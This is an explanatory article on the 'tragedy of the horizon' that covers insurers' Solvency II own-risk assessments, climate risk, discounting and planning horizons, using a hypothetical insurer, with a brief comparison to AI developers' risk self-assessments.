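# The tragedy of the horizon: how firms assess long-term threats, from climate risk in insurance to AI

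## What is a firm's own risk assessment, and how far ahead does it look?

In 2015 Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, used the phrase "tragedy of the horizon" to describe how firms and governments plan a few years ahead, while the worst damage from climate change will come decades later. Insurers are a natural test of the idea because they sell protection against storms and floods, some of their commitments run for half a century or more, and European law requires each insurer to assess regularly what could ruin it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write similar assessments of their own products, but the concern there may instead be that a danger appears before the next assessment is done.

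### What an insurer does and how it can fail

An insurer collects premiums, invests them, and pays claims later, when houses burn or policyholders die. Because it can't know the claims in advance, it sets aside an estimate of what it owes, called technical provisions. In the European Union, Solvency II, the law on insurers' capital, risk management and supervision, has set the rules for that estimate since 2016. The directive's recitals (the numbered reasons at its head, available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex) equate the provisions with the price another insurer would charge to take over the obligations today. The assets left after provisions and other debts are, broadly, the insurer's own funds, which serve as its cushion against losses.

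The cushion can shrink if claims exceed the provisions or investments lose value. *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* (Hausruckinger and Hanika, 2026) recalls three shocks that disrupted the industry: Hurricane Andrew in 1992, asbestos liabilities between 1970 and 1990, and the financial crisis of 2008. These shocks developed at very different speeds. Andrew crossed Florida in hours, while workers who breathed in asbestos fibres fell ill and sued decades later, and insurers had to pay under policies they had priced without considering such claims. An insurer can pass on part of a risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but this helps only if the reinsurer can pay.

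Under Solvency II, insurers must hold capital against such shocks. The Solvency Capital Requirement is the amount an insurer needs to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes over one year. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page in the online rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), defines it as the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. This is the loss that only the worst 0.5% of possible results for the year would exceed. EIOPA coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU. The calculation includes only risks that the firm can quantify, and it covers existing policies and those the firm expects to sell in the next twelve months.

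Most insurers calculate their Solvency Capital Requirement with a standard formula. Some have their supervisor's permission to use their own model. Hausruckinger and Hanika count only 31 groups and 148 single companies with this permission at the end of 2023, but those firms write more than half of European premiums. Insurers must also meet a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement. An insurer that falls below this minimum and cannot meet it again within a short period loses its licence.

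### How the ORSA works

A formula built for a whole industry will fit some firms badly, so Solvency II also requires every insurer to assess its own risks and capital needs and report the results to its supervisor. This is called the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, the rulebook page for Article 45 of the directive, lists what the assessment must contain. The insurer must work out how much capital it needs, given its particular risks, its strategy and the amount of risk it has agreed to bear. It must check that it continuously meets the legal capital requirements. It must also judge how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement.

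Each firm chooses its own method, but EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) specify who does what. The board steers the work and challenges the results, and people from across the company contribute. They list every material risk, meaning any that could change a decision if the board knew of it, including those nobody can put a number on, such as damage to the firm's reputation. For each risk, the firm decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it by other means such as reinsurance, or both. Where appropriate, it tests the material risks against bad scenarios. It then projects its future capital needs and plans how it would raise money if it fell short. The firm is supposed to use the conclusions in business planning and in designing new policies, and EIOPA warns that producing a report or filling in templates is not enough to comply.

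The ORSA paperwork consists of a standing policy, a record of each assessment detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate, an internal report for staff, and a report for the supervisor. None of these documents is public, and EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) explicitly describes the supervisory report as non-public. Outsiders therefore learn what ORSAs contain mostly from surveys that supervisors publish.

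Article 45 also forbids using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, so an insurer that records an alarming risk for the 2050s does not automatically have to hold more capital. This gives firms less reason to hide bad news, but it also means that a frank assessment can be ignored. Supervisors can separately require extra capital from a firm whose capital requirement doesn't reflect its real risks or whose governance is deficient. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite the German life insurer Signal Iduna, on which the national supervisor imposed such an add-on in 2023 because of weaknesses in cyber and IT security.

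Article 45 has so far required only a "regular" assessment, plus a new one after any significant change in the firm's risks. The guidelines define "regular" as at least once a year. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, applies from 30 January 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires an annual ORSA, but allows small and non-complex insurers to do one every two years unless their supervisor objects. The United States has a similar annual requirement, but Hausruckinger and Hanika note that it exempts individual insurers with direct premiums below $500 million.

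EIOPA may shorten its guidelines. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covers 13 sets of them, including the ORSA set. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, counts about 83 proposed deletions out of 294 guidelines. EIOPA argues that the text is redundant or that firms already do what it describes. The Actuarial Association of Europe, for which Hadjistyllis writes, replies that the guideline may be the reason firms behave consistently.

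The ORSA may not change decisions as much as the rules suggest. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite a 2016 survey of 80 Spanish insurers in which 71.8% saw great value in it for risk culture and decision-making. They also cite a 2015 survey by the Casualty Actuarial Society, an actuaries' professional body, in which 77% of companies reported no more than minor changes to how they assess capital adequacy and 84% reported little or no effect on how they allocate capital internally. The second survey deserves more weight because it covered what firms had changed, and firms can easily praise the ORSA without changing anything. Both surveys date from the first years of the regime, so habits may have changed since.

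### Three time spans inside one insurer

Imagine a Swedish insurer called Norrvik. It sells home insurance, which customers renew every year, and pensions. It has €1 billion of assets, €800 million of technical provisions and no other debts, which leaves own funds of €200 million.

The shortest period Norrvik assesses is one year. Its actuaries, the specialists who price insurance risks, estimate that the company would lose more than €120 million in only one year out of 200, perhaps through a terrible storm season and a market crash together. Its Solvency Capital Requirement is therefore €120 million, and it holds €80 million more than that.

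A small risk of ruin over twelve months adds up over longer periods. If a firm had exactly a 1 in 200 chance of ruin every year, independent of other years, its chance of ruin would be about 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. Norrvik can rebuild its cushion and raise its prices along the way, so the thirty-year figure probably overstates the danger while the weather stays as it is. If storms get worse, the yearly chance goes up.

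The next span is the business plan, which at Norrvik covers five years and projects more home policies on the coast. A firm's planning horizon is the number of years its plan covers, commonly three to five. The ORSA tends to stop at the same point, though the law doesn't require it to. Article 45 refers to risks in "the short and long term", and the EIOPA guidelines require insurers to project their capital needs *at least* over their planning period, and further where appropriate. Yet when EIOPA surveyed ORSAs for its 2021 opinion, it found that insurers commonly used a horizon of three to five years, so many looked no further than the minimum.

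A customer who buys a Norrvik pension at 30 may retire at 65 and draw it until 95, so the company could still be paying 65 years after making the promise. To match such payments, Norrvik has bought thirty-year bonds and an office building that it plans to keep for thirty years.

The one-year standard still takes those decades into account, because the technical provisions include the expected payments on the pension for the customer's whole life, converted into today's money. The one-year limit applies to the period in which something may go wrong. For policies that pay out on death, for instance, the standard formula has an insurer calculate how much its provisions would rise if death rates immediately and permanently increased by 15%. The test covers effects far into the future, but only those of a shock that happens today. The standard barely captures a danger that builds slowly and isn't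 yet included in the estimates.

### Physical risk, transition risk and scenario analysis

Climate change can affect an insurer in two ways. The first is physical risk, which is loss from the direct effects of climate change, such as floods, storms and heat. If heavier rain floods the towns where Norrvik insures homes, its claims go up. EIOPA counts both sudden events and slow changes, such as rising seas, as physical risk.

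Transition risk is loss from the move to a low-carbon economy. If the government banned renting out offices that waste energy, Norrvik's building would lose value even without storm damage. A new carbon tax, or just the expectation of one, can push down the price of an investment within days.

Past claims are a poor guide to losses in an unprecedented climate, so insurers use scenario analysis. They work out what would happen to the firm in a particular future, without estimating how likely that future is. EIOPA gives an example based on a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the study's baseline, river floods in Sweden cause expected damage of €228 million a year. With the same economy, this rises to €780 million at two degrees of global warming and €1,544 million at three degrees. If Norrvik pays €5 million in river-flood claims in an average year now, and its claims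 grow in proportion to the national damage, it would pay about €17 million a year at two degrees and €34 million at three.

EIOPA calls this kind of estimate a rough approximation. Norrvik's houses may stand on higher or lower ground than the average Swedish house. But the board can use the estimate to ask whether customers would pay premiums high enough to cover €34 million, and whether a reinsurer would still take a share of the risk.

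### AI self-assessments and four measures of time

Companies that build advanced AI carry out a newer kind of self-assessment. Under a company policy, an industry code or a law, a developer evaluates the severe risks from its own models, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. As with the ORSA, the firm that creates the risk also examines it, and usually knows more about it than any outsider. But an ORSA mainly examines whether the insurer will still be able to meet its obligations, while an AI self-assessment mostly examines harm that the firm's product could do to other people, whatever happens to the firm.

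To compare the two, it helps to distinguish four lengths of time that are easily confused. The *assessment horizon* is how far ahead a risk assessment looks, which is five years for Norrvik's ORSA. The *review interval* is the time between one assessment and the next, which for Norrvik is one year. These can vary independently. For example, a firm might review its risks every month but never look past the end of the year.

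*Lead time* is the time a firm needs to put a defence in place once it has recognised a threat. Norrvik might need three years to move its home business away from a flood plain, because it would have to change its prices, negotiate new reinsurance and find customers elsewhere. *Arrival time* runs from the moment when someone could first have recognised the threat until the threat does harm, so a firm that notices late has less time left to act. Norrvik's arrival time may be thirty years for the worst river floods and three weeks for a newly discovered way of breaking into its computers. The floods lie beyond the horizon of every ORSA that Norrvik will write for the next quarter of a century, and the break-in could be over before the company starts its next one.

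## What did Mark Carney mean by the tragedy of the horizon?

Carney introduced the phrase in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a speech he gave on 29 September 2015 at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. He was then chairman of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 group of large economies. Governments were due to meet in Paris two months later to negotiate a climate agreement. Insurers' losses from extreme weather had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year over the previous decade, after adjusting for inflation. Carney asked why the world wasn't doing more about climate change.

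### Why the people in charge do not act

Carney argued that the worst harm from climate change will come after the period most decision-makers have to think about. It lies beyond the business cycle, the swing from boom to slump that shapes managers' plans, and beyond the political cycle, which ends at the next election. It also lies beyond the horizon of central banks, whose legal mandates confine them to nearer dangers. The horizon for monetary policy, which sets interest rates to control inflation, is two to three years. For financial stability it is longer, but typically extends only to the end of the credit cycle, the rise and fall of lending, which Carney put at about a decade. In a footnote he added that credit ratings, the grades agencies give to borrowers, typically cover only the next three to five years.

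The people who could act also gain little by acting. A company that pays for a cleaner power station in 2015 spends the money then, but most of the benefit goes to people who can't yet vote or buy anything. Carney concluded that the present generation has "no direct incentive to fix" the problem.

Waiting makes the problem harder to solve, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and warming depends on the total. Any limit on warming implies a carbon budget, the amount that the world can still emit. In a speech a year later, *Resolving the climate paradox* (2016), Carney cited a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 onwards. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year until it starts to cut, and then cuts by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. If it starts at once, it has 50 years to reach zero. If it waits ten years, it has 30, and if it waits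 twenty, it has only ten, so each yearly cut must be five times as large as if it had started at once.

Carney therefore warned that by the time the threat to the financial system becomes obvious, it may be too late to prevent the worst. If rebuilding the energy system takes thirty years and a central bank looks ten years ahead, the bank will not foresee the damage until twenty years after the work should have begun.

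### From central banks to business plans

In his speech at Lloyd's, Carney did not mention the ORSA or its planning horizon, and he referred to Solvency II only briefly, as a good example of an international standard. He was fairly optimistic about general insurers, which cover property and accidents, because most of their policies are short-term and they can change their prices at each renewal. In 2016 he cited the investor Warren Buffett, who had given the same reason for saying that climate change did not threaten his company's insurance business.

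He was less confident about later decades. Rising losses could make kinds of insurance that were then profitable unviable, and two departments of the same insurer could work against each other. If Norrvik's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, stopped insuring buildings on a stretch of coast, property prices there might fall, and Norrvik could lose money on any of those buildings its investment managers had bought.

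Carney later applied the idea to firms' planning horizons. In *A New Horizon* (2019), he cited a survey by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks and insurers. The survey covered 90% of the British banking sector and found that banks planned an average of four years ahead. That was too short for climate risks to appear in full, or for ambitious climate policies to take effect. Almost three quarters of the banks had begun to treat climate change like other financial risks, but only one in ten had a long-term strategy for it. Insurers' horizons were similar. In 2021, EIOPA found that their ORSAs commonly stop at three to five years.

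### The horizon and the commons

Carney modelled his phrase on the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. In Hardin's example, each herder on a shared pasture gains the full value of every animal he adds but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so together the herders ruin it. Carney said in 2015 that the solution lies in property rights and limits on supply. If one person owned the pasture, the owner would bear the whole loss from overgrazing and so have a reason to prevent it.

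The herders in Hardin's story suffer from their own overgrazing and could in principle agree on a limit, whereas many of the victims in Carney's aren't born yet and can't bargain with anyone. Climate change has both features, since today's emitters also harm one another. Stein (2022) argues that Hardin understated the tragedy of the commons by concentrating on users whose effects are small and immediate. On this account, slower harms such as climate change make the tragedy worse because the delay is another reason people overuse what they share.

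In a later BBC lecture, *From Climate Crisis to Real Prosperity*, Carney (2020) discussed the commons at greater length. He traced the tragedy of the commons to market failure and the tragedy of the horizon to human frailty. He dismissed property rights as a global solution because a few private landlords would have to own the whole world. He called a price on pollution essential, but said carbon prices averaged only $3 a tonne worldwide, far below the $75 he thought the world would need by 2030.

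His explanation of the horizon problem changed too. In 2015 he stressed incentives and mandates, but in *The Philosophy and Practice of Tackling Climate Change* (2024), a lecture in Toronto, he said that people are "irrationally impatient". The two explanations suggest different remedies. An official with a three-year mandate may care about 2060 but have no authority to act on it, so a government would have to change the mandate. Impatience might instead call for rules that bind people to decisions they would otherwise postpone.

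### What Carney proposed and what he rejected

Carney's main proposal in 2015 was that companies disclose what they emit today and how they plan to reach net zero, the point at which they add no more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, but they differed so much that investors could not easily compare companies. He suggested that an industry group design a single voluntary standard. Investors could then pay less for the shares of badly prepared companies, and governments could learn from how the market reacted to their policies.

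Two further measures would make the disclosures more useful. One was a carbon price corridor, in which a government announces minimum and maximum future prices for emissions and raises both over time. If the 2035 corridor ran from €50 to €100 a tonne, an investor could calculate that a steelmaker emitting a million tonnes a year would pay €50 million to €100 million that year. The other was stress testing, which estimates how a firm would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. Insurers already did this for storms, and Carney thought the same technique could reveal climate losses many years away.

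Carney opposed changing capital rules to speed up green investment. If a regulator let a bank hold less capital against a loan to a wind farm simply because wind power is clean, the bank would be less able to absorb losses, even if the wind farm was just as likely to default as any other borrower. He said history shows the danger of using such rules for other purposes.

He also warned that the financial system could correct its short-sightedness too fast. Burning between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal would use up the carbon budget for limiting warming to two degrees. Companies could not burn most of the rest within that budget without expensive technology to capture the carbon, but investors were still paying for those reserves. Sectors that extract fossil fuels and other resources, or that depend heavily on energy, accounted for about a third of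 the world's shares and bonds. If investors all changed their minds about these assets at once, falling prices could force some of them to sell, which would push prices down further. Carney called this a climate "Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how financial crises follow long periods of calm.

By 2016 Carney could cite the example of the four largest American coal producers, which had together lost more than 99% of their market value since the end of 2010. Three had filed for bankruptcy. The causes included cheap natural gas as well as tighter regulation. Carney also calculated that about 90% of the value of a typical German utility bond came from payments more than five years away. If investors begin to doubt those payments, the bond loses value immediately, so a transition risk can hurt an insurer within the period its business plan covers, even when the physical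 damage would come much later.

### Is the problem time, or who pays?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) that short time horizons are not the main cause of climate change. He is answering people who blame impatient stock markets rather than Carney in particular, but the objection also applies to Carney's argument. In Roe's view, firms pollute because other people bear most of the harm, which economists call an externality. A firm that planned a century ahead would still pollute if most of the damage fell on others.

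Roe's main example is DuPont, an American chemical company with a reputation for thinking long term. For six decades it released a highly toxic chemical while making Teflon, although it knew of the danger and could have reduced the pollution cheaply. An investor who held its shares for all sixty years still made money, even though DuPont's conduct became public. Oil companies also forecast energy demand decades ahead, and they still sell oil.

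Some decisions that look short-sighted are profitable for the firm on average. Roe imagines 1,000 firms that each gain $1 million by harming outsiders, and only one of them gets caught and pays $50 million. That firm looks foolish afterwards, but each firm faced an expected cost of only $50,000 for its $1 million gain, so a longer view would not have changed the decision. Delay can also help a polluter avoid paying. By the time the victims fall ill, the company may no longer exist, the cause may be hard to prove, or the deadline for suing may have passed.

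Roe classes a cost that falls on future generations as an externality because those generations take no part in today's markets, and Carney's own description fits this account. The remedy would be a carbon tax or regulation that makes polluters pay. Roe worries that politicians will try to lengthen investors' horizons instead, because a carbon tax loses votes.

One reply is that some investors own so much of the economy that they bear the harm themselves. An index fund owns shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, so if one of them worsens the floods that damage the others, the fund loses money and has a reason to restrain the polluter. Roe objects that index funds own only about 20% of the American stock market, that about half the economy is in private companies, and that much of the harm falls on people rather than on company profits. Where index funds do restrain polluters, they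 do so because they bear the cost of the damage, whatever their time horizon.

In Eco-Business' *The real tragedy of the horizon*, Lisa Sachs of Columbia University reports that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that 19% of the present value of the fund's American shares was at risk under current climate policies. The manager also said that its mandate limited how forcefully it could respond. This supports Roe's view that foresight alone is not enough, but Carney had also identified mandates as an obstacle in 2015.

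Carney's supporters can also point out that he saw time as only part of the problem. He wanted the carbon price to rise until it would "offset fully the externality", and Roe wants a carbon tax to do the same. The Canadian magazine Policy Options likewise blames both the tragedy of the horizon and the tragedy of the commons, along with a third "tragedy" of the transition. People still disagree about how much a longer view would achieve without a price on emissions.

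Roe has the better argument about emissions, but the horizon matters more for an insurer's own survival than Roe's general conclusion suggests. By Roe's own test, a firm is short-sighted if it takes a quick gain that later costs the firm itself more. Norrvik would meet this test if it expanded on a flood-prone coast to gain five good years, then faced decades of claims on houses it could neither reprice fast enough nor stop insuring. A thirty-year assessment could prevent that mistake. The case for a long-term assessment is even stronger for Norrvik's pensions and office building, which it can't reprice every January.

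But Norrvik can protect itself without cutting emissions. If it raises its prices or stops insuring homes on the coast, homeowners bear more of the loss. Carney described places in the Caribbean where storms had made private insurance impossible to get. Banks there stopped offering mortgages, house prices collapsed and residents abandoned whole neighbourhoods. Barmes, Feyertag and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the 'tragedy of the horizon'*, warn that a narrow focus on financial risk can hurt the people most exposed to climate change and least able to reduce that exposure.

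### The disclosure task force and the verdict after ten years

The Financial Stability Board acted on Carney's main proposal within three months. It launched the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a group from industry that published a voluntary standard in 2017. A 2018 review of some 1,800 companies found that most already published information matching at least one of its recommendations, but they often left out the financial effects. Few carried out scenario analysis systematically. In Trellis' interview *Mark Carney on how we get finance to act on climate*, Carney said that 1,200 of the world's largest companies were reporting against the standard by early 2021. Britain, New Zealand and Switzerland had by then announced plans to make reporting compulsory.

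Regulators and lawmakers have since reversed some of this progress. EDHEC Climate Institute's *From the Tragedy of the Horizon to the Tragicomedy of Climate Disclosure* describes how the US securities regulator adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, put it on hold within a month because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court in 2025. By the end of that year, EU lawmakers had agreed to exempt many companies from the EU's reporting law.

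Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies fossil fuels and financial markets, reviewed the speech for its tenth anniversary in 2025. It credits Carney with bringing climate change into boardrooms and still regards disclosure as an essential foundation. But emissions were still rising, the world was heading for 2.5 to 3 degrees of warming or more, and most investment took little account of the climate. Carbon Tracker blames incentives that remain too short-term and economic models that understate the damage from high temperatures. It concludes that the voluntary approach has failed and that governments must regulate. Environmental Defence's *Statement to central banks and prudential supervisors* (2025) also calls voluntary disclosure insufficient.

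The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, places more of the blame on governments. Politicians could pass reporting laws and put off the harder work of raising carbon prices and ending fossil-fuel subsidies, so disclosure became a substitute for the policies it was meant to support. The institute also notes that Carney never promised disclosure would be enough. In 2015 he said the market could adjust only if government policies and new technologies were credible as well.

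The past decade was therefore a poor test of his whole plan, because it brought the disclosures but few adequate carbon prices. Carbon Tracker sees the result as proof that incentives are still too short-term. Roe's theory would also explain it, because polluters still didn't pay, so rising emissions alone can't show which of them is right. The decade is still evidence against the hope that better information alone would move enough money.

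Some critics now want to use the rules that Carney preferred to leave alone. In *Beyond Data*, Monnin (2025) calls for macroprudential policy, or measures that protect the financial system as a whole. The EDHEC Climate Institute wants supervisors to change their rules so that financial firms benefit from managing climate risk and financing the transition.

Others think the phrase is becoming outdated. According to an NZCity article from November 2025, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, now calls climate change "an imminent danger" rather than a tragedy of the horizon. Climate change could cost the EU economy up to 5% of its annual output by 2030, which is within the period covered by an insurer's five-year plan written in 2025.

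## How does a short planning horizon hide a slow risk?

Some climate damage will occur by 2030, but most will come after a five-year plan written in 2025 has ended. Four things help keep those later losses out of an insurer's assessment: plans that stop at a fixed year, discounting, yearly contracts, and managers who leave before the harm occurs.

### Cut-offs and discounting

If Norrvik looks exactly five years ahead, its assessment includes a storm loss in year five but not an identical loss in year six. Such a cut-off gives every later loss a weight of zero, however large or certain it is.

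Discounting gives losses gradually less weight the later they occur. Norrvik can earn a return on money it holds now, so it needs less than €100 million today to pay a later loss of €100 million. At a return of 5% a year, it would have to set aside about €78 million for a loss in year five and €23 million for one in year thirty. A five-year cut-off leaves out the loss in year thirty entirely.

The difference matters even more when losses recur. Suppose worsening floods will cost Norrvik an extra €10 million a year from year 11 to year 40. Discounted at 5%, these losses add up to €94 million today, so the board could justify spending tens of millions now to prevent them. A five-year cut-off excludes all of these losses, so any spending to prevent them looks like a waste.

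A high discount rate can hide a distant loss almost as well as a cut-off can. *What do you think about climate finance?* (Stroebel and Wurgler, 2021) surveyed 861 finance academics, finance professionals and public officials. One question was what rate governments should use to discount the uncertain benefits of a climate investment that pays off in 50 years. The median answer was 4% among the public officials and 9% among people in the private sector. At 4%, a benefit of €100 million in 50 years is worth €14 million today, but at 9% it is worth only €1.3 million. A board can at least see a discount rate and argue about it, whereas a cut-off can go unnoticed because it is just the last year in the spreadsheet.

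A short window also makes it hard to see a rare event becoming more common. Suppose warming raises the yearly chance of such an event in equal steps, from 0.5% (1 in 200) in the first year to 2% in the thirtieth. The chance of at least one event over the thirty years is then 31%, compared with 14% if the yearly chance had stayed at 0.5%. Over the first five years, the chance is 3% instead of 2.5%. A board that looks five years ahead would see almost no difference between a stable climate and one in which the yearly risk quadruples.

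*Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to pass on part of their risk. Investors in these bonds can lose their money if a disaster strikes. In the model, allowing for warming lowers the price of a 20-year bond by about 12.5%, with a smaller effect on shorter bonds. Most catastrophe bonds on the market last only three to five years, so investors can learn little from their prices about risk in later decades.

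Researchers have used short windows too. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) points out that an early attempt to estimate the combined effects of climate change on insurers' investments and claims covered only a sudden shock within one year. That attempt could not show how the risk would develop.

The length of the planning horizon can change which risk looks most serious. Stroebel and Wurgler asked their respondents to rank five climate risks to businesses and investors, with 1 as the most important. Over the next five years, regulation came first with an average rank of 1.9. Physical risk came third at 3.1, behind the risk that customers, employees and others change their preferences. Over thirty years, physical risk came first at 2.2 and regulation second at 2.6. Private-sector respondents put the same risks first over each period.

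Only 7.5% of the people contacted replied to the survey, and 55% of those who gave their occupation were academics, so the respondents don't represent investors in general. People who worry about the climate were probably more likely to answer, and the less worried respondents ranked regulation as the top risk over both periods. Still, an insurer that shared the majority's views and looked only five years ahead would prepare mainly for new carbon rules, even though it expected floods and storms to matter more in the long run.

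### Yearly contracts and short careers

Swedish law limits home insurance contracts to a year. EIOPA's *Report on non-life underwriting and pricing in light of climate change* (2021) explains that short contracts protect customers from being stuck with an insurer they dislike. Short contracts also give insurers a reason not to look far ahead. EIOPA found that insurers commonly left climate change out of their pricing because they could raise premiums at the next renewal. These insurers expected the trend to enter their data gradually through each year's claims. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2021) told EIOPA that underwriters concentrate on the current risk because most contracts are short.

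But an insurer that learns only from past claims can underestimate a rising risk indefinitely. Suppose Norrvik's expected claims rise by 3% a year as the climate changes, and it bases each year's price on its average claims over the previous twenty years. Its estimate will be about 26% too low. The next year it will update the average and again be 26% too low, because expected claims will have risen too. A ten-year average would cut the shortfall to 15%, but a few lucky or unlucky years would then distort the price more. Norrvik could correct the error by adding a forecast of the trend.

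The people who set the prices may also have left their jobs before the losses arrive. Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write in *(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing* that executives and politicians do not normally look beyond their own mandates of two to five years. The paper offers no measurements to support this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, describes a version of the problem called "underwriter hazard", in which underwriters gain by selling more policies now and leave the consequences to their successors.

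Suppose a manager at Norrvik earns the company an extra €2 million a year by insuring houses on an exposed coast. Each year there is a 1 in 40 chance of a €100 million loss, an average of €2.5 million a year, so the business loses money in the long run. Yet a manager who stays five years has an 88% chance of leaving with five years of good results and no such loss. According to the paper, mature insurance regulation limits these incentives fairly well, so they may be weaker at Norrvik than in less regulated firms.

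### Can danger itself make people less patient?

A manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to care about what happens to the firm in thirty years. Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply similar reasoning to humanity in *The Paradox of Doom*, arguing that the risk of extinction makes people less patient.

In the model, each person has a chance *m* of dying in any year, and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person treats the two risks alike, because either would prevent them from enjoying the future, and gives next year's wellbeing a weight of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) compared with this year's. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves worries less about their own death. If the population is constant, a birth makes up for each death, so *m* drops out and the weight is 1 − *M*. *M* remains because extinction would kill their descendants too.

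Suppose such a person has no other reason to discount the future. If they believe the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, they give wellbeing in 50 years about 95% of the weight they give wellbeing today. If they come to believe the risk is 1%, the weight falls to about 60%. The paradox is that believing the risk is higher makes long-term projects look less worthwhile, including projects to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this could help explain why societies invest too little in preventing catastrophes, from climate change to pandemics and dangerous AI.

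They allow that people might still support a measure if they believed it would reduce the risk. This is a large exception, since people who pay for such a measure presumably expect it to work. But even when a measure works, its benefit is smaller if the risk is high. With a constant yearly risk of 1%, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and halving the risk adds another 100. With a yearly risk of 10%, it can expect ten more years, and halving the risk adds only ten.

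The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays constant. If the danger lasted only a few decades, surviving them would lead to a long and fairly safe future, and people would have a strong reason to pay for protection. The paper is also purely theoretical and doesn't test whether people who fear extinction save or invest less.

A firm's owners could become similarly impatient if they expected it to fail soon. The effect should be small for a well-capitalised insurer, because a 1 in 200 chance of ruin each year would add only about half a percentage point to its discount rate.

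### Looking too short a distance and reviewing too slowly

The following model, which is this reference's own, shows how far ahead a firm needs to look. It uses the assessment horizon *H*, the review interval *R*, the lead time *L* and the arrival time *T*. It assumes that each assessment finds every recognisable threat that will do harm within the horizon, and that the firm starts work on a defence as soon as it finds one.

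Take first a slow threat that scientists recognised long ago, such as rising seas. The harm comes within the firm's horizon *H* years before it happens. If the firm has just completed a review, it won't notice until the next one, up to *R* years later. That may leave only *H* − *R* years to build a defence that takes *L* years. The firm can be sure of finishing in time only if

*H* ≥ *L* + *R*.

If *H* is shorter than this but at least as long as *L*, the firm may still be in time if a review happens to fall early enough. If *H* is shorter than *L*, the firm will always be late.

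An insurer that reviews its risks every year and needs ten years to change its business would have to look at least 11 years ahead to be ready in time. If it looks only three years ahead, it notices a threat between two and three years before the harm, so its defence is ready seven to eight years too late. Monthly reviews would give it almost three years of warning, but its defence would still be about seven years late, so it has to look further ahead or find a faster defence.

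Norrvik is in a better position on its flood plain. It looks five years ahead and needs four years to respond, allowing one year between reviews and three to move its home business elsewhere. A five-year horizon can therefore be long enough. In *Enhancing banks' and insurers' approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), the Bank of England similarly tells firms to consider how long they would need to adapt their business model when they choose how far ahead to look.

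A sudden threat is different because nobody can recognise it in advance, however far ahead they look. Once it becomes recognisable, the firm has *T* years before the harm. It may wait up to *R* years for its next review and then needs *L* years to respond, so it can be sure of being in time only if

*T* ≥ *L* + *R*.

Suppose criminals discover a weakness in Norrvik's computers and need three weeks to exploit it. Norrvik's engineers could fix the weakness in two days. A yearly review would stop the attack only if it fell within the first 19 days, a chance of about 1 in 20. Extending the company's planning horizon from five years to fifty would make no difference. A weekly check would be enough, because even a seven-day wait and two days of work would leave 12 days to spare.

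Together, the two conditions require the smaller of *H* and *T* to be at least *L* + *R*. A firm can fail by not looking far enough ahead or by reviewing too slowly, and slow reviews may be the greater worry for AI developers.

The model underestimates the lead time, because real assessors overlook threats and real boards hesitate. It may overstate the danger from sudden threats, since firms don't have to wait for the next scheduled review. Insurers must carry out a new ORSA after a significant change in their risks, and many firms monitor their computers continuously, though this only helps if somebody notices the change.

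### Can an insurer rely on raising its prices?

The timing model partly supports insurers who say they don't need a long horizon. If Norrvik can raise its home premiums within a year, its lead time is one year, and with yearly reviews a two-year horizon is enough. This year's premium only has to cover this year's storms. If Norrvik charged its customers extra now for storms in 2050, they could move to a cheaper rival. According to EIOPA, the AAE considers the argument valid from an individual insurer's point of view.

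Stuart Kirk made a similar argument about banks in May 2022, when he was head of responsible investing at HSBC's asset management business. He told a *Financial Times* conference that the bank's average loan lasted six years. He added that the state of the planet in the seventh year was "irrelevant to our loan book" (Baxter-Derrington, *HSBC AM global head of responsible investing*; Barrett, 2022, *There's a reason why regulators want bankers to start planning for climate change now*). On one slide, he claimed that even if climate risk wasn't negligible, it was "too far in the future to matter for most companies".

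Kirk said he did not doubt climate science and wanted more finance for adapting to a warmer world. HSBC suspended him and said the remarks did not reflect its views, although Barrett notes that executives had approved the speech months earlier. A sympathetic article in Trellis argued that insiders already knew the financial effects of climate change are small over the periods for which companies usually invest, and that Kirk had only said so openly.

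Kirk's reasoning works for a single loan that the borrower repays in year six. But a bank keeps lending, and a six-year loan made in year five runs until year 11. Many borrowers also repay an old loan by taking out a new one. Suppose a factory owner has to do this in year six, when lenders expect floods to close the factory in year seven. They may refuse the new loan, and the owner may then default on the old one a year before the expected floods. The Bank of England says firms should consider this refinancing risk when they set a horizon.

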